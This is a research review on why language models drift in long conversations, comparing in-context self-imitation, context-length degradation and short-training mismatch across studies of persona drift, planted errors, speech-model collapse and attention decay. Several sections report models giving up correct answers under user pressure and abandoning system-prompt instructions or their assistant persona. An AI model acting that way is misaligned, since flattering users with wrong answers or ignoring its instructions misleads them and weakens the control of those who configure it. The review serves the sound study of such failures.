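A correct history also gives the model 99 examples of the task done well. Larger models may learn more from these examples, so their near-perfect accuracy could partly come from in-context learning. The contexts were short, since a hundred turns of single words and numbers probably take up only a few thousand tokens. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about many turns than about very long texts.

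### Why reasoning changes the result

The reasoning models are an exception to the idea that more capable models imitate more. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards models for successful answers, which may make them less inclined to continue a pattern. The experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

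Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop them from doing worse after histories with planted errors, even when the researchers supplied written-out reasoning for each earlier turn. This comparison is harder to interpret because the earlier reasoning stayed in the context and the researchers had to put errors into it too.

The scoring makes the reasoning result harder to interpret. By the paper's definition, a reply is right if it changes the previous total by the correct amount, even if the previous total was wrong. A model that recalculated the true total from all the messages would be marked wrong whenever the previous total was wrong. Yet the reasoning models scored well while apparently ignoring their earlier answers. If the scoring used the true total, models without reasoning would lose points for carrying a planted error forward, and some of the self-conditioning would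 be an artefact of the scoring.

Self-conditioning may also occur outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### Larger models and identity drift

An earlier study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), found more drift in larger models. It tested nine models, with 20 conversations each. In each conversation, two copies of a model discussed 36 personal questions on subjects such as friendship and regret. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the models filled in 14 psychological questionnaires, which gave 40 measures of personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. The table shows how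 many of these measures had no statistically significant change.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Mixtral (8x7B, 8x22B) | 27 | 19 | – |
| Qwen2 (7B, 72B) | 20 | 16 | – |

The smaller model in each family was more stable, often because it said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Larger models made up personal experiences, which then became part of their context. This is consistent with in-context learning, but it also meant that the larger models had different conversations, so the result doesn't show that they would drift more in the same one.

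The test for stability may also make small models look more stable than they are. If a model's questionnaire answers vary a lot by chance, a real change is less likely to be statistically significant. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, reports that larger versions of Flan-PaLM gave more reliable personality scores. The same change could therefore be easier to detect in a larger model.

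Questionnaires can miss changes in behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models given a strong persona rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, but observers' ratings of the persona fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

Later evidence on assigned personas suggests the opposite. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted their seven models into three size classes: the smaller member of each open family, the larger member, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving up one class reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 points (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 23). Even the largest models lost some of the persona.

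The two studies may not conflict. Choi and colleagues gave the models no persona in this comparison, so there was no persona instruction to forget and the conversation could shape the model's identity. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put a persona in the system prompt, which larger models may have followed better. The earlier replies in their interviews were also mostly in character, so a model that learns more quickly from context should keep the persona longer. If in-context learning causes drift, stronger models should drift more only when the conversation departs from the instruction.

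The newest models don't follow a simple trend either, since the persona gap after coding sessions was large for Claude Opus 5 and almost absent for GPT-6. In Ding and colleagues' main comparison, neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model was enough to predict the size of the gap.

### Wrong suggestions and repeated mistakes

Another way to test whether stronger models are easier to influence is to have a user suggest wrong answers. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 models on three sets of medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. Each model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, the user suggested a different wrong answer and asked whether it would switch. This repeated until the model switched or no wrong answers remained.

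The table lists the models from smallest to largest and covers only MedQA. For each model, it shows the share of questions on which the model kept the right answer to the end, and its accuracy when it saw all the options at once.

| Family | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | −9.7, +7.2, −8.9, −22.0 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B, 70B) | −20.4, −22.8, −17.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B, 72B) | +10.7, −11.6, −3.9, −1.7 |
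| Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B, 32B) | +0.9, −52.3, −55.8, −64.2 |

Guo and colleagues reasonably conclude that increasing model size does not solve the problem, but whether it makes the problem worse varies by model family. Gemma 3's largest model lost the most in its family, while Qwen2.5's largest lost little.

The Qwen3 results look more like guessing than persuasion. The three larger models kept the right answer about 6 percent of the time on MedQA and 13 percent on the other two datasets. A model that flipped a coin at every choice would keep it 6.3 percent of the time after four choices and 12.5 percent after three. These models also switched to right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, so the prompt or answer format may have caused the failure.

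Larger models sometimes accepted suggestions more often, whether right or wrong. In one test on difficult case reports, the user suggested a new option after the model had answered "none of the above." Llama 8B switched to the new option 52 percent of the time when it was right and 22 percent of the time when it was wrong. For Llama 70B, the figures were 93 and 60 percent. GPT-5.2 switched to right options about as often as Llama 70B, but to wrong ones only 20 percent of the time.

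The paper also reports that larger models' scores dropped especially sharply when they had to keep answering "none of the above". The size of those drops is doubtful, because the table's baseline column repeats the scores for choosing the right answer. The final scores don't depend on that baseline. On MedQA, Llama 8B kept answering "none of the above" to the end 53 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Llama 70B.

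These conversations were only a few turns long, so context length is unlikely to have caused the losses. But a model may accept a suggestion because the suggestion is persuasive or because the model tends to agree with users, and neither requires learning from repeated examples.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition more directly by planting the same wrong answer several times in a model's earlier replies. On a set of hard science questions, 70 percent of Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers matched the planted one after two repetitions, compared with 45 percent for Gemma 2 2B. After ten repetitions, about 99 percent matched for both models.

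This pattern is consistent with faster learning, since the larger model reached a similar level after fewer examples. Qwen2.5 7B also copied more than Qwen2.5 3B at every dose, but Llama 8B copied slightly less than Llama 3B. The measure leaves out questions that the model got right, so it shows what kind of mistakes a model made but not how often it resisted the planted answer.

Commercial models differed even more. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question in a set from real users, then repeated the test with one of the model's own answers shown five times in the conversation. The average number of different answers per question fell from 49 to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 42 to 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 48 to 46 for GPT-4.1. All three models are highly capable, so general ability does not explain why GPT-4.1 copied so little.

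One comparison on programming tasks suggests that seeing their own mistakes harms larger models less. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared models that reflected on their failed program with models that tried again without seeing it. Reflection lowered the success rate by 6.1 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters but made no difference at 7 billion. The larger model may have imitated its failed program less, or it may have been better at finding the fault.

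### Other differences between small and large models

Larger models often come with more training data, more work on instruction following and a later release date. Any of these differences could explain why the effect was smaller in larger models in Temkit's tests on past verdicts. They could also explain newer agents' resistance to pressure in the trading simulation.

Comparing models within a family removes only some of the differences other than size. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested two Nemotron models, the smaller based on Llama 3.1 and the larger on Llama 3.3. Their larger Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it is unclear whether it should count as much larger than the 4-billion-parameter model.

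Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can change a model's susceptibility without changing its size. After three planted mistakes, Gemma 2 2B scored 55 percent on school science questions. Nam and colleagues raised this to 71 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 88 percent by also including planted mistakes in the training. If a developer gave only its larger model this kind of training, the model's lower susceptibility could be wrongly attributed to its size.

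### A cleaner comparison

A better experiment would use several sizes of one model family, with the same training data and post-training. Arora and colleagues came close to this with artificial data, training models of roughly 8 to 114 million parameters with equal computation. But to keep computation equal, they made 80 passes through the data for the smallest model and only 5 for the largest. Computation and the number of passes cannot both be equal across sizes, so it would help to run the comparison once with each held equal.

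Every model should then read the same conversations, some with loaded turns, which pull against the instruction, and others with only neutral ones. With dose and length varied separately, the experimenter could fit this formula for each model:

log-odds of drift = *a* + *b* × loaded turns + *c* × total turns

Here *a* reflects the model's starting tendency, *b* the effect of each loaded turn, and *c* the effect of each added turn regardless of content. If drift comes from in-context learning, *b* should rise with model size, and if it comes from degradation, *c* should be positive and shrink with size. A firmer prior would lower *a* without changing *b*. The formula assumes linear effects, so the experimenter would need to test several doses to check whether the effects level off.

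Estimating the two slopes separately matters because opposite changes in them can cancel out. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.03 for a small model, while *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.005 for a large one. With 10 loaded turns in a conversation of 40, the log-odds of drift rise by 3.2 in both models. A study that measured only total drift would find no effect of size, even though the large model learned more from each loaded turn and degraded much less with length.

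Interference could also produce a positive *b*, so the experiment would need conversations with reversed content as well. Because most model families have only three or four sizes, the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison in several families before treating a trend as general.

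## Tests of the mismatch with short training conversations

According to the mismatch explanation, models drift in long conversations because their training did not prepare them for these. The training data may contain few long texts, so the model has little practice in using information from thousands of tokens back. It may contain long texts but few conversations with many turns. Or it may contain long conversations but almost no late examples of an important behaviour, such as a refusal at turn 60.

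Each gap calls for different data. Books train a model on distant text but not on many turns, and long friendly chats add turns but no late refusals. Examples of late behaviour are especially easy to leave out of training data. Suppose one training conversation in 100 reaches turn 60, and one in 100 of those contains a request at that turn that the model should refuse. Then only one conversation in 10,000 shows a refusal at turn 60. If the assistant cooperates at turn 60 in all the other long conversations, the model might even learn to agree in late turns. Unlike the other two gaps, this one would push drift in a particular direction, toward agreement.

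### Conversation lengths in training and in use

The two open training datasets examined in *Fixing It in Post* contain much shorter conversations than some real conversations that researchers have used to study drift.

| Conversations | Length |
|---|---|
| Tulu (training data) | 95.5 percent have one message and one reply |
| SmolTalk (training data) | 70 percent are longer, nearly all with three or six turns |
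| Real chats in AttuneBench | Five or six exchanges on average |
| Real chats used by Huang and colleagues | Five to ten exchanges |
| Real chats in *DelusionEval* | Long enough to supply 350 earlier messages |
| Main coding session used by Ding and colleagues | 1,242 user turns |

Researchers chose these real conversations for particular studies, so they don't show how long a typical chat is. Most chats may be nearly as short as those in the training data, but some users have conversations far longer than any in Tulu or SmolTalk. The gap may be smaller for commercial models, because their developers can train on private data with longer conversations.

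### Rarely trained distances

The best-tested gap is the lack of practice with distant text. A training sequence of *L* tokens contains *L* − *i* pairs of tokens that are *i* positions apart. A distance of 1,400 tokens therefore occurs 1,296 times in two sequences of 2,048 tokens, but 2,696 times in one sequence of 4,096. The total number of tokens is the same, but the longer sequence gives the model about twice as much practice at that distance.

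This helps explain An and colleagues' results with two small models. The model with the 4,096-token window could retrieve hidden numbers from contexts of about 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens. The model with the 2,048-token window needed about a trillion training tokens to do the same.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* derives a limit on how much training can change the attention that a position receives. The limit is proportional to how often that position contributes to training, and it seems to count only training at the position itself. Since the same weights compute attention at every distance, some of what a model learns at short distances may carry over to longer ones.

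An and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar distances cause failures in finished models, using a method called STRING that needs no further training. It changes the distances that the model uses when it computes attention:

1. In a text of nine tokens, the last token normally sees the text at distances 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.
2. STRING drops the rarest distances, here 6, 7 and 8, and reuses common ones, giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0.
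3. It then adds a small constant to the reused distances, so that the nearest tokens still appear nearest.

With STRING, the average score for finding hidden numbers rose from 67.8 to 85.7 across seven models, and Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 66.0 to 95.2. The text and the models' weights stayed the same, so the original long distances must have been part of the problem. However, STRING also makes distant text look closer, which could help even if large distances weaken attention for some reason other than their rarity in training.

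The improvement also depended on the task. On a benchmark with 128,000-token contexts, Llama 3.1 70B's score for tracing the values of variables rose from 59.2 to 95.6, while its score for aggregating information from across the text rose only from 39.8 to 50.0.

These tests measure retrieval. An and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's retrieval became much worse at distances beyond about 90,000 tokens. Distances between tokens that were rare in training are therefore a poor explanation for drift in conversations of a few thousand tokens. A more plausible explanation is that the model had too little training on conversations with many turns, or on how to behave late in a conversation.

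### Training on longer conversations

If short training conversations cause drift, longer ones should reduce it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a patient in therapy, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a partner in casual conversation. They used dialogues of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns. A larger Llama model judged whether each line fitted the persona description, and the 8B model received a higher reward when the line did.

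Compared with the model before this training, the share of consistent lines rose by 58.5 percent for the conversation partner, 20.6 percent for the student and 37.6 percent for the patient. It also stayed high as the dialogues grew longer. The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the final model, so the model may partly have learned to write lines that this judge scores highly. However, human ratings of ten dialogues supported the finding that consistency improved.

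The mismatch explanation predicts this result, but the reward could have reduced drift even if in-context learning had caused it. The judge compared each line only with the persona description, so a model could earn the reward by following the description and giving little weight to the conversation.

One failure that Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to fix fits this second account better. Simulated patients with depression often became cheerful after a few turns of therapy, sometimes after only one. A lack of long training conversations cannot explain a failure after one turn. The researchers also acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes in tone or perspective. For example, a patient who has received good advice may have reason to sound more hopeful.

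Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example dialogues, improved consistency less than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that exposure to long dialogues is not enough to prevent drift. But the example dialogues probably contained drift themselves, because they came from models that had not been trained for consistency.

Graf and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on conversations of up to eight user messages. Its late answers improved, but it is again unclear whether the model became familiar with later turns or learned to attend less to earlier ones. Training against self-imitation, such as Nam and colleagues' training with planted mistakes, directly targets the second effect.

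### Voice agents that lose ground with depth

Another approach is to compare existing models that probably had different training. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 configurations of audio-language models as voice agents. The agent leads a customer through a fixed procedure, such as an insurance claim, and the customer interrupts. The test contains 428 interruptions in 45 conversations of 19 to 40 messages. A judge compares the model's next reply with GPT-4o Audio's and decides which does more to advance the procedure.

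The win rate fell as the conversation went on for 24 of the 26 configurations other than GPT-4o Audio itself. Each additional user message lowered the log-odds of winning by an average of 0.053 for open-weight models and 0.016 for closed ones. At these rates, ten more user messages would lower a 50 percent win rate to 37 percent for a typical open-weight model and 46 percent for a typical closed one.

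All the models received the same prewritten conversations, so the open-weight models' lag cannot be explained by their imitating more of their own mistakes. Tang and colleagues say the gap is consistent with training mostly on short, single-turn or speech-recognition data. But they cannot separate the effect of training data from the effects of model size and how well a model connects speech with text.

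The researchers' other results make the last possibility serious. When they replaced the audio with transcripts, nine open-weight configurations gained about 8 percentage points on average, while six Gemini configurations did equally well with both. If transcripts also slowed the open-weight models' decline over long conversations, that decline would come at least partly from processing speech. Several configurations are the same model with reasoning switched on or off, so there are fewer independent comparisons than configurations.

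### Speech models that collapse after several minutes

Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time. They produce tokens continuously, so their context fills within minutes. Two studies from October 2026 examined why these models break down in long sessions, and neither attributes the breakdown to short training conversations alone.

In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played recordings of human conversations to five models for up to an hour. Two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only the last four minutes in context. Both produced gibberish in all 40 of their runs, starting after about 13 minutes on average.

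The researchers suspected a mismatch in the cache, where a model stores its computations for earlier tokens. In Moshi's fine-tuning code, every training segment starts with an empty cache, so the model can always attend to a first entry that it computed without earlier context. In a long conversation, the model eventually discards this entry to make room for new ones.

When the researchers kept this entry, neither model produced gibberish in any of the tests. Keeping a different early entry instead failed in at least one run. Shifting every position by 100,000 did not change when the breakdown began, so unfamiliar position numbers were not the cause. Gibberish appeared even when the audio input was only silence, which shows that the conversation's content was not necessary for the breakdown.

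With the first entry in place and a penalty on recently used words, both models could speak for an hour without producing gibberish. They needed no further training, so avoiding this failure did not require training on hour-long conversations. Longer training segments might also solve the problem. According to the instructions for Moshi's fine-tuning code, shorter segments may make the model fall silent sooner.

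The link to training is still a hypothesis, because the code for Moshi's original training and for PersonaPlex's training is not public. In one PersonaPlex run, the first entry received over 60 percent of the attention once the window had begun to slide. Losing an entry that the model relies on so heavily could cause problems regardless of how long the training segments were.

The same model can break down because of its cache and, separately, repeat itself because it copies its own words. When Kim, Godiva and colleagues inserted the word "purple" into the models' recent speech, both models repeated it. After 32 insertions, it made up 28.4 percent of PersonaPlex's words over the next 20 seconds and less than 10 percent of Moshi's.

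Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, trained three models on conversations of about ten minutes. The teacher for each model was a copy of that model that restarted every couple of minutes with a summary of the conversation so far. The student processed the whole conversation without a break and learned to match the teacher's predictions.

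At 8 to 10 minutes, the training raised PersonaPlex's conversation quality from 1.29 to 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 5. But at 18 to 20 minutes, about twice the training length, the speech of all three trained models barely matched the text they were generating, with word error rates between 88.7 and 99.6 percent.

If the mismatch explanation is right, the gains from training should disappear once conversations run longer than the training sessions. But the untrained models also got worse over time, so the training may only have delayed the same decline. Training another copy on five-minute sessions would show whether the collapse comes earlier when the training sessions are shorter.

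Shortening the context worked better than this training. When Kim, Lee and colleagues kept only the start of the context, including the prompt, and roughly the last ten seconds, PersonaPlex's quality at 8 to 10 minutes rose to 4.28 without additional training. Old context therefore causes much of the harm. But this result fits all the explanations, because removing old context takes away both patterns to imitate and text that competes for attention, and also returns the model to a familiar length.

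Training on long conversations may also weaken behaviour that those conversations never contain. The simulated users never interrupted, and after a version of the training that also compressed older context, MiniCPM-o 4.5 responded to 71 percent of interruptions, down from 87 percent. The other two models showed no such drop.

### Matched models with different training conversations

A better test would start from one base model and give several copies the same amount of training on conversations of different shapes. An and colleagues came close to this, but they varied the length of pretraining texts and measured retrieval. For the assistant that has to write formal English, researchers could use four training sets of 80 million tokens each:

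| Training set | Conversations | Exchanges in each | Tokens in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200,000 | 2 | 400 |
| Wordy | 10,000 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Long | 10,000 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Long with slang | 10,000 | 40 | 8,000 |

In the first three sets, the user writes neutrally. In the last, the user becomes casual halfway through, but the assistant stays formal. The researchers could make each conversation in the "long" set by joining 20 short ones, so that both copies are trained on nearly the same words. Each exchange would have to make sense on its own. Since the short set repeats the system prompt more often, the researchers would ideally also match the number of tokens in the assistant's replies.

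Each copy would then face neutral and casual conversations of 10, 40 and 80 exchanges.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| In long neutral conversations, the "wordy" copy drifts less than the "short" one | Lack of practice with distant text contributes to drift |
| In long neutral conversations, the "long" copy drifts less than the "wordy" one | Lack of practice with many turns contributes to drift |
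| Only the "long with slang" copy drifts less, and only in casual conversations | The model lacked practice in staying formal late, or has now learned to discount casual messages |
| All four copies drift equally | Short training conversations are not an important cause |

If the "short" copy doesn't drift in neutral conversations, unfamiliar length alone isn't enough to cause drift. Unfamiliar length might still make the model more susceptible to slang, which would show up in the casual conversations.

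The third result needs a further comparison with short conversations where the user is casual from the start. If the "long with slang" copy also resists slang better than the other copies in these conversations, it has probably learned to discount casual messages in general. If it does better only late in a conversation, lack of practice at that stage is the more likely cause. The tests with 80 exchanges would also help, because a benefit from familiarity should fade beyond the 40 exchanges used in training, while a general habit of discounting slang should last longer.

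## Measurements inside the model

If an assistant has stopped writing formally by turn 40, its replies don't show whether the instruction to write formally no longer reaches the model's computations or still reaches them but is outweighed. With open models, researchers can also measure the model's internals, mostly attention weights (each token's share of attention) and activations (the vectors of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer).

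Attention to the system prompt should fall under every explanation of drift, so a measured fall cannot distinguish in-context learning from context-length degradation. A model that attends more to its earlier replies has to attend less to something else, even if length itself does no harm.

### The origin of the attention-decay account

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that drift occurs because attention to the system prompt decays. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French."

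At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what the model does in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the London question, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the results of 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts.

Llama 2 followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo held up better but still lost about 10 percent.

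The model under test also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. This looks like in-context learning, since the model could only have picked up the behavior from the conversation. But part of the increase may come from the model ceasing to follow its own instruction. One system prompt tells it to answer only in meows and purrs, which prevents it from following most other instructions. When it stops meowing, its score on the partner's instruction could rise even if it has learned nothing.

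Drift also occurred when the partner had no system prompt, so it does not require a conflicting persona. Such a conversation is still not neutral, because the partner's messages give the model examples of ordinary chatbot language.

### Attention that falls in steps

To look for a cause, Li, Liu and colleagues tracked one attention head in the smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next round.

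Simple dilution would not produce these steps. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token system prompt would get 10 percent of it in a 500-token context and 7 percent after the model had written another 200 tokens. Its share would fall by the same amount no matter who wrote those tokens.

The researchers offer a geometric explanation. Attention takes weighted averages of vectors, and an average of vectors that point in similar directions also points roughly that way. The system prompt's vectors occupy a narrow cone of directions, and the model's own new tokens stay close to that cone. The user's messages bring in new directions, so the cone that holds the whole conversation widens, and the system prompt's cone becomes a smaller part of it:

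system prompt's part of the cone ≲ ε^(*d*₂−*d*₁)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the numbers of dimensions the cone spans before and after the user's messages, and ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.1, three new dimensions would reduce the system prompt's part to roughly a thousandth.

The proof leaves out some of the model's layers and describes the size of cones, not the attention weights themselves. In this theory, new directions cause the harm rather than length, so a short message in another language could do much more damage than a long one that resembles the system prompt. The original attention-decay account is therefore closer to interference than to a pure effect of length.

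### Restoring the lost attention

If too little attention to the system prompt causes drift, increasing that attention should reduce drift. Li, Liu and colleagues increased it with a method called split-softmax. If the system prompt's share of attention is π, the method replaces it with π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks all the other shares in proportion. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10 percent becomes 32 percent, and a share of 1 percent becomes 10 percent.

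Such a change can damage other abilities, so the researchers compared methods at equal drops in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Split-softmax preserved the instruction at least as well as repeating the system prompt, and better than a method that compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt. The experiment used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

Extra attention to an instruction makes the model follow it more closely, but this does not show that a loss of attention caused the drift. If an assistant had learned to be informal from casual messages, extra attention to the formality instruction could still make it more formal.

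The timing also fits the account poorly. Split-softmax did better than repeating the prompt early in the conversation and worse later, although its formula gives small shares the largest relative boost. (The comparison is uneven, because repetition keeps adding new copies of the prompt.)

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether length is the problem. The test boosted attention to the instruction by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the context length, as offsetting dilution would require. In conversations, this boost tended to improve adherence, but no more than a constant boost with the same average. That is evidence against dilution, but only modest evidence if the conversations were short, because the two boosts would then be nearly the same. Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, the logarithm rises by only 20 percent.

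### What the first study left open

Li, Liu and colleagues did not vary the content while holding the length constant. Their main drift curve comes from the 70-billion-parameter model, and their attention curve comes from a single head of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the study doesn't show that conversations with a larger loss of attention also had more drift. The researchers describe their observation as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two.

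They also found that the version of Llama 2 7B trained on human feedback gave its system prompt more attention than the base version did, so training can change how much attention an instruction keeps. Although the study is best known for attention decay, its conclusion attributes drift fundamentally to a mismatch between training on single exchanges or plain text and use in open-ended dialogue. Their finding about the partner's instruction is also one of the earlier signs of in-context learning.

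### Why attention weights can mislead

A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose the first token in the context gets 60 percent of the attention but has a value vector of length 0.1, while an instruction token gets 2 percent and has a value vector of length 10. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.06, and the instruction token contributes one of length 0.2, more than three times as long.

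Models often put heavy attention on a few tokens, known as attention sinks, that carry little information. For this reason, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* calls attention weights an unreliable proxy for the flow of information. It argues that whether the prompt is still readable depends on the trace it leaves in the model's activations.

That trace can also reach later tokens indirectly. For example, a formality instruction affects the first reply, and the activations for that reply carry information about formality. Later tokens can use those activations without attending to the instruction. Direct attention to the system prompt could therefore fall while the instruction's total influence stayed the same.

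A model can also attend strongly to an instruction and still not follow it. In Liu's retrieval tests, attention mass explained little unless the context contained contradictory answers.

### Replies that line up with earlier replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that when a model acting as an agent writes each token of a reply, it attends unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a chart of attention. They call the associated tendency to repeat old replies conversational inertia.

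In Qwen3-8B, about 9 percent of attention went to earlier replies and 2 percent to the diagonal bands, averaged over eight games and other tasks. Those averages alone are weak evidence that the model favors the bands. A band reaching five tokens to either side covers 11 tokens, so if replies were 50 tokens long, evenly spread attention would also put about 22 percent of the attention on replies within the band. The charts are better evidence, because the diagonals stand out clearly from the text around them.

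As the history grew, attention to the model's earlier replies rose, attention to the system prompt fell, and attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence of imitation rather than an effect of length. The user's text was growing too, so the result does suggest that the model's attention favours its own replies. Qwen3-8B also scored lower with the full history (54.4 on average) than with only the last six rounds (64.9). But the full history contains both more tokens and more replies to imitate, so this comparison does not separate the effect of length from the effect of imitation.

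A maze experiment separates in-context learning from context-length degradation. Agents always started from the same square, after a history of four moves. In one version the moves led efficiently to that square (left, left, up, up), and in the other they went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Agents did far worse after the second history, although both had the same number of moves.

When the agent could see only the last six rounds, it reached the goal in about 3 percent of the runs that started with the back-and-forth history. The four bad moves dropped out of view within a few steps, so after that the agent must have been continuing a pattern in its own replies. When the researchers periodically cleared all but the latest round, the success rate rose to about 33 percent. Imitation may not explain the whole difference between the two histories, because the efficient one also showed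 the agent more of the maze.

### Training against imitation

Wan and colleagues used the difference between long and short histories to train models to imitate themselves less:

1. At each step of a task, the model proposes one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the recent part.
2. If the two actions differ, they form a preference pair, with the short-history action as the preferred one.
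3. The agent carries out the long-history action, so the data include the poor situations that imitation leads to.
4. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the other. The model sees only the short history during this training.

The method does not require a record of which action was right. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs for each of the eight tasks and adjusted about 0.4 percent of the model's parameters.

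| Model | History in view | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 54.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Last six rounds | 58.6 | 58.7 |

Qwen improved and Llama hardly changed. Wan and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker inertia. In a crafting game, Llama repeated its last action 6 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for Qwen.

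Qwen's larger gain with the full history is hard to explain by training mismatch, because training included no long histories. Both this gain and the attention data fit a reduction in imitation. Diagonal attention fell by more than 10 percent, and it fell more than attention to earlier replies in general.

Part of the gain may simply have come from Qwen learning to play these particular games better, since short histories led to better actions on average and the researchers trained and tested on the same eight tasks. They don't claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the poor performance, and their training also changed the model in other ways.

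### Does copying count as learning?

Copying fits the broad definition of in-context learning, and earlier research identifies induction heads as a possible mechanism for both. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what came after it.

A model can repeat its earlier wording without having inferred anything about how it should behave. Suppose an assistant that began formally has opened its last ten replies with "Ha!" A model that only copies would open the next one the same way. If the user then asked for a table or a letter in Spanish, where the old wording has no obvious place, that model should become formal again, whereas a model that had inferred that the conversation was casual should write a casual letter in Spanish.

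Tian's results on style suggest more than word-for-word copying, because some of the effect persisted when the task changed. The diagonal pattern, however, fits an agent that keeps choosing the same move.

We can group copying with learning when choosing between the three explanations, because copying depends on what the context contains and doesn't require the instruction's influence to weaken. The difference between copying a phrase and inferring a standard of behaviour matters more for predicting how far drift will spread. A copied phrase may disappear when the task changes, while an inferred standard may carry over to a request unrelated to anything earlier in the conversation.

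### Finding the Assistant Axis

Activations can show changes in persona that attention weights cannot. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that measures how much a model is acting in its usual assistant persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, using five system prompts per role and 240 questions. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for the model's normal answers. The axis is then:

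Assistant Axis = average for normal answers − average for fully played roles

A reply's position is its projection onto this axis, with higher values closer to the assistant. The axis closely matches the main way the role vectors differ, so the researchers did not simply impose the contrast on the data.

Pushing activations away from the assistant end of the axis made models more likely to claim a human past or a new name, and pushing activations towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona. Position on the axis therefore affects behaviour as well as correlating with it.

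### Drift that depends on the subject

Lu and colleagues then followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code. They were also mostly stable when helping with writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat. All three models moved well away from the assistant end when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. The pattern held whichever of three models played the user.

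The models had no system prompt in these conversations, so fading attention to one can't have caused the drift. The number of turns alone doesn't explain it either, since coding conversations with as many turns produced little drift. The researchers matched conversations by turn and not by token count, so differences in reply length could still contribute. The direction of the drift is also hard to explain by degradation, because these models moved away from their default behaviour.

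The result is not clear evidence of gradual learning either. The user's latest message alone predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis. The user's messages in a therapy conversation may become more emotional over time, while the model responds to each one much as it would have at the start. An experimenter could check this by sending each late message in a fresh conversation, reworded where it depends on earlier ones. If the model's position were the same as in the original conversation, the history would have contributed little.

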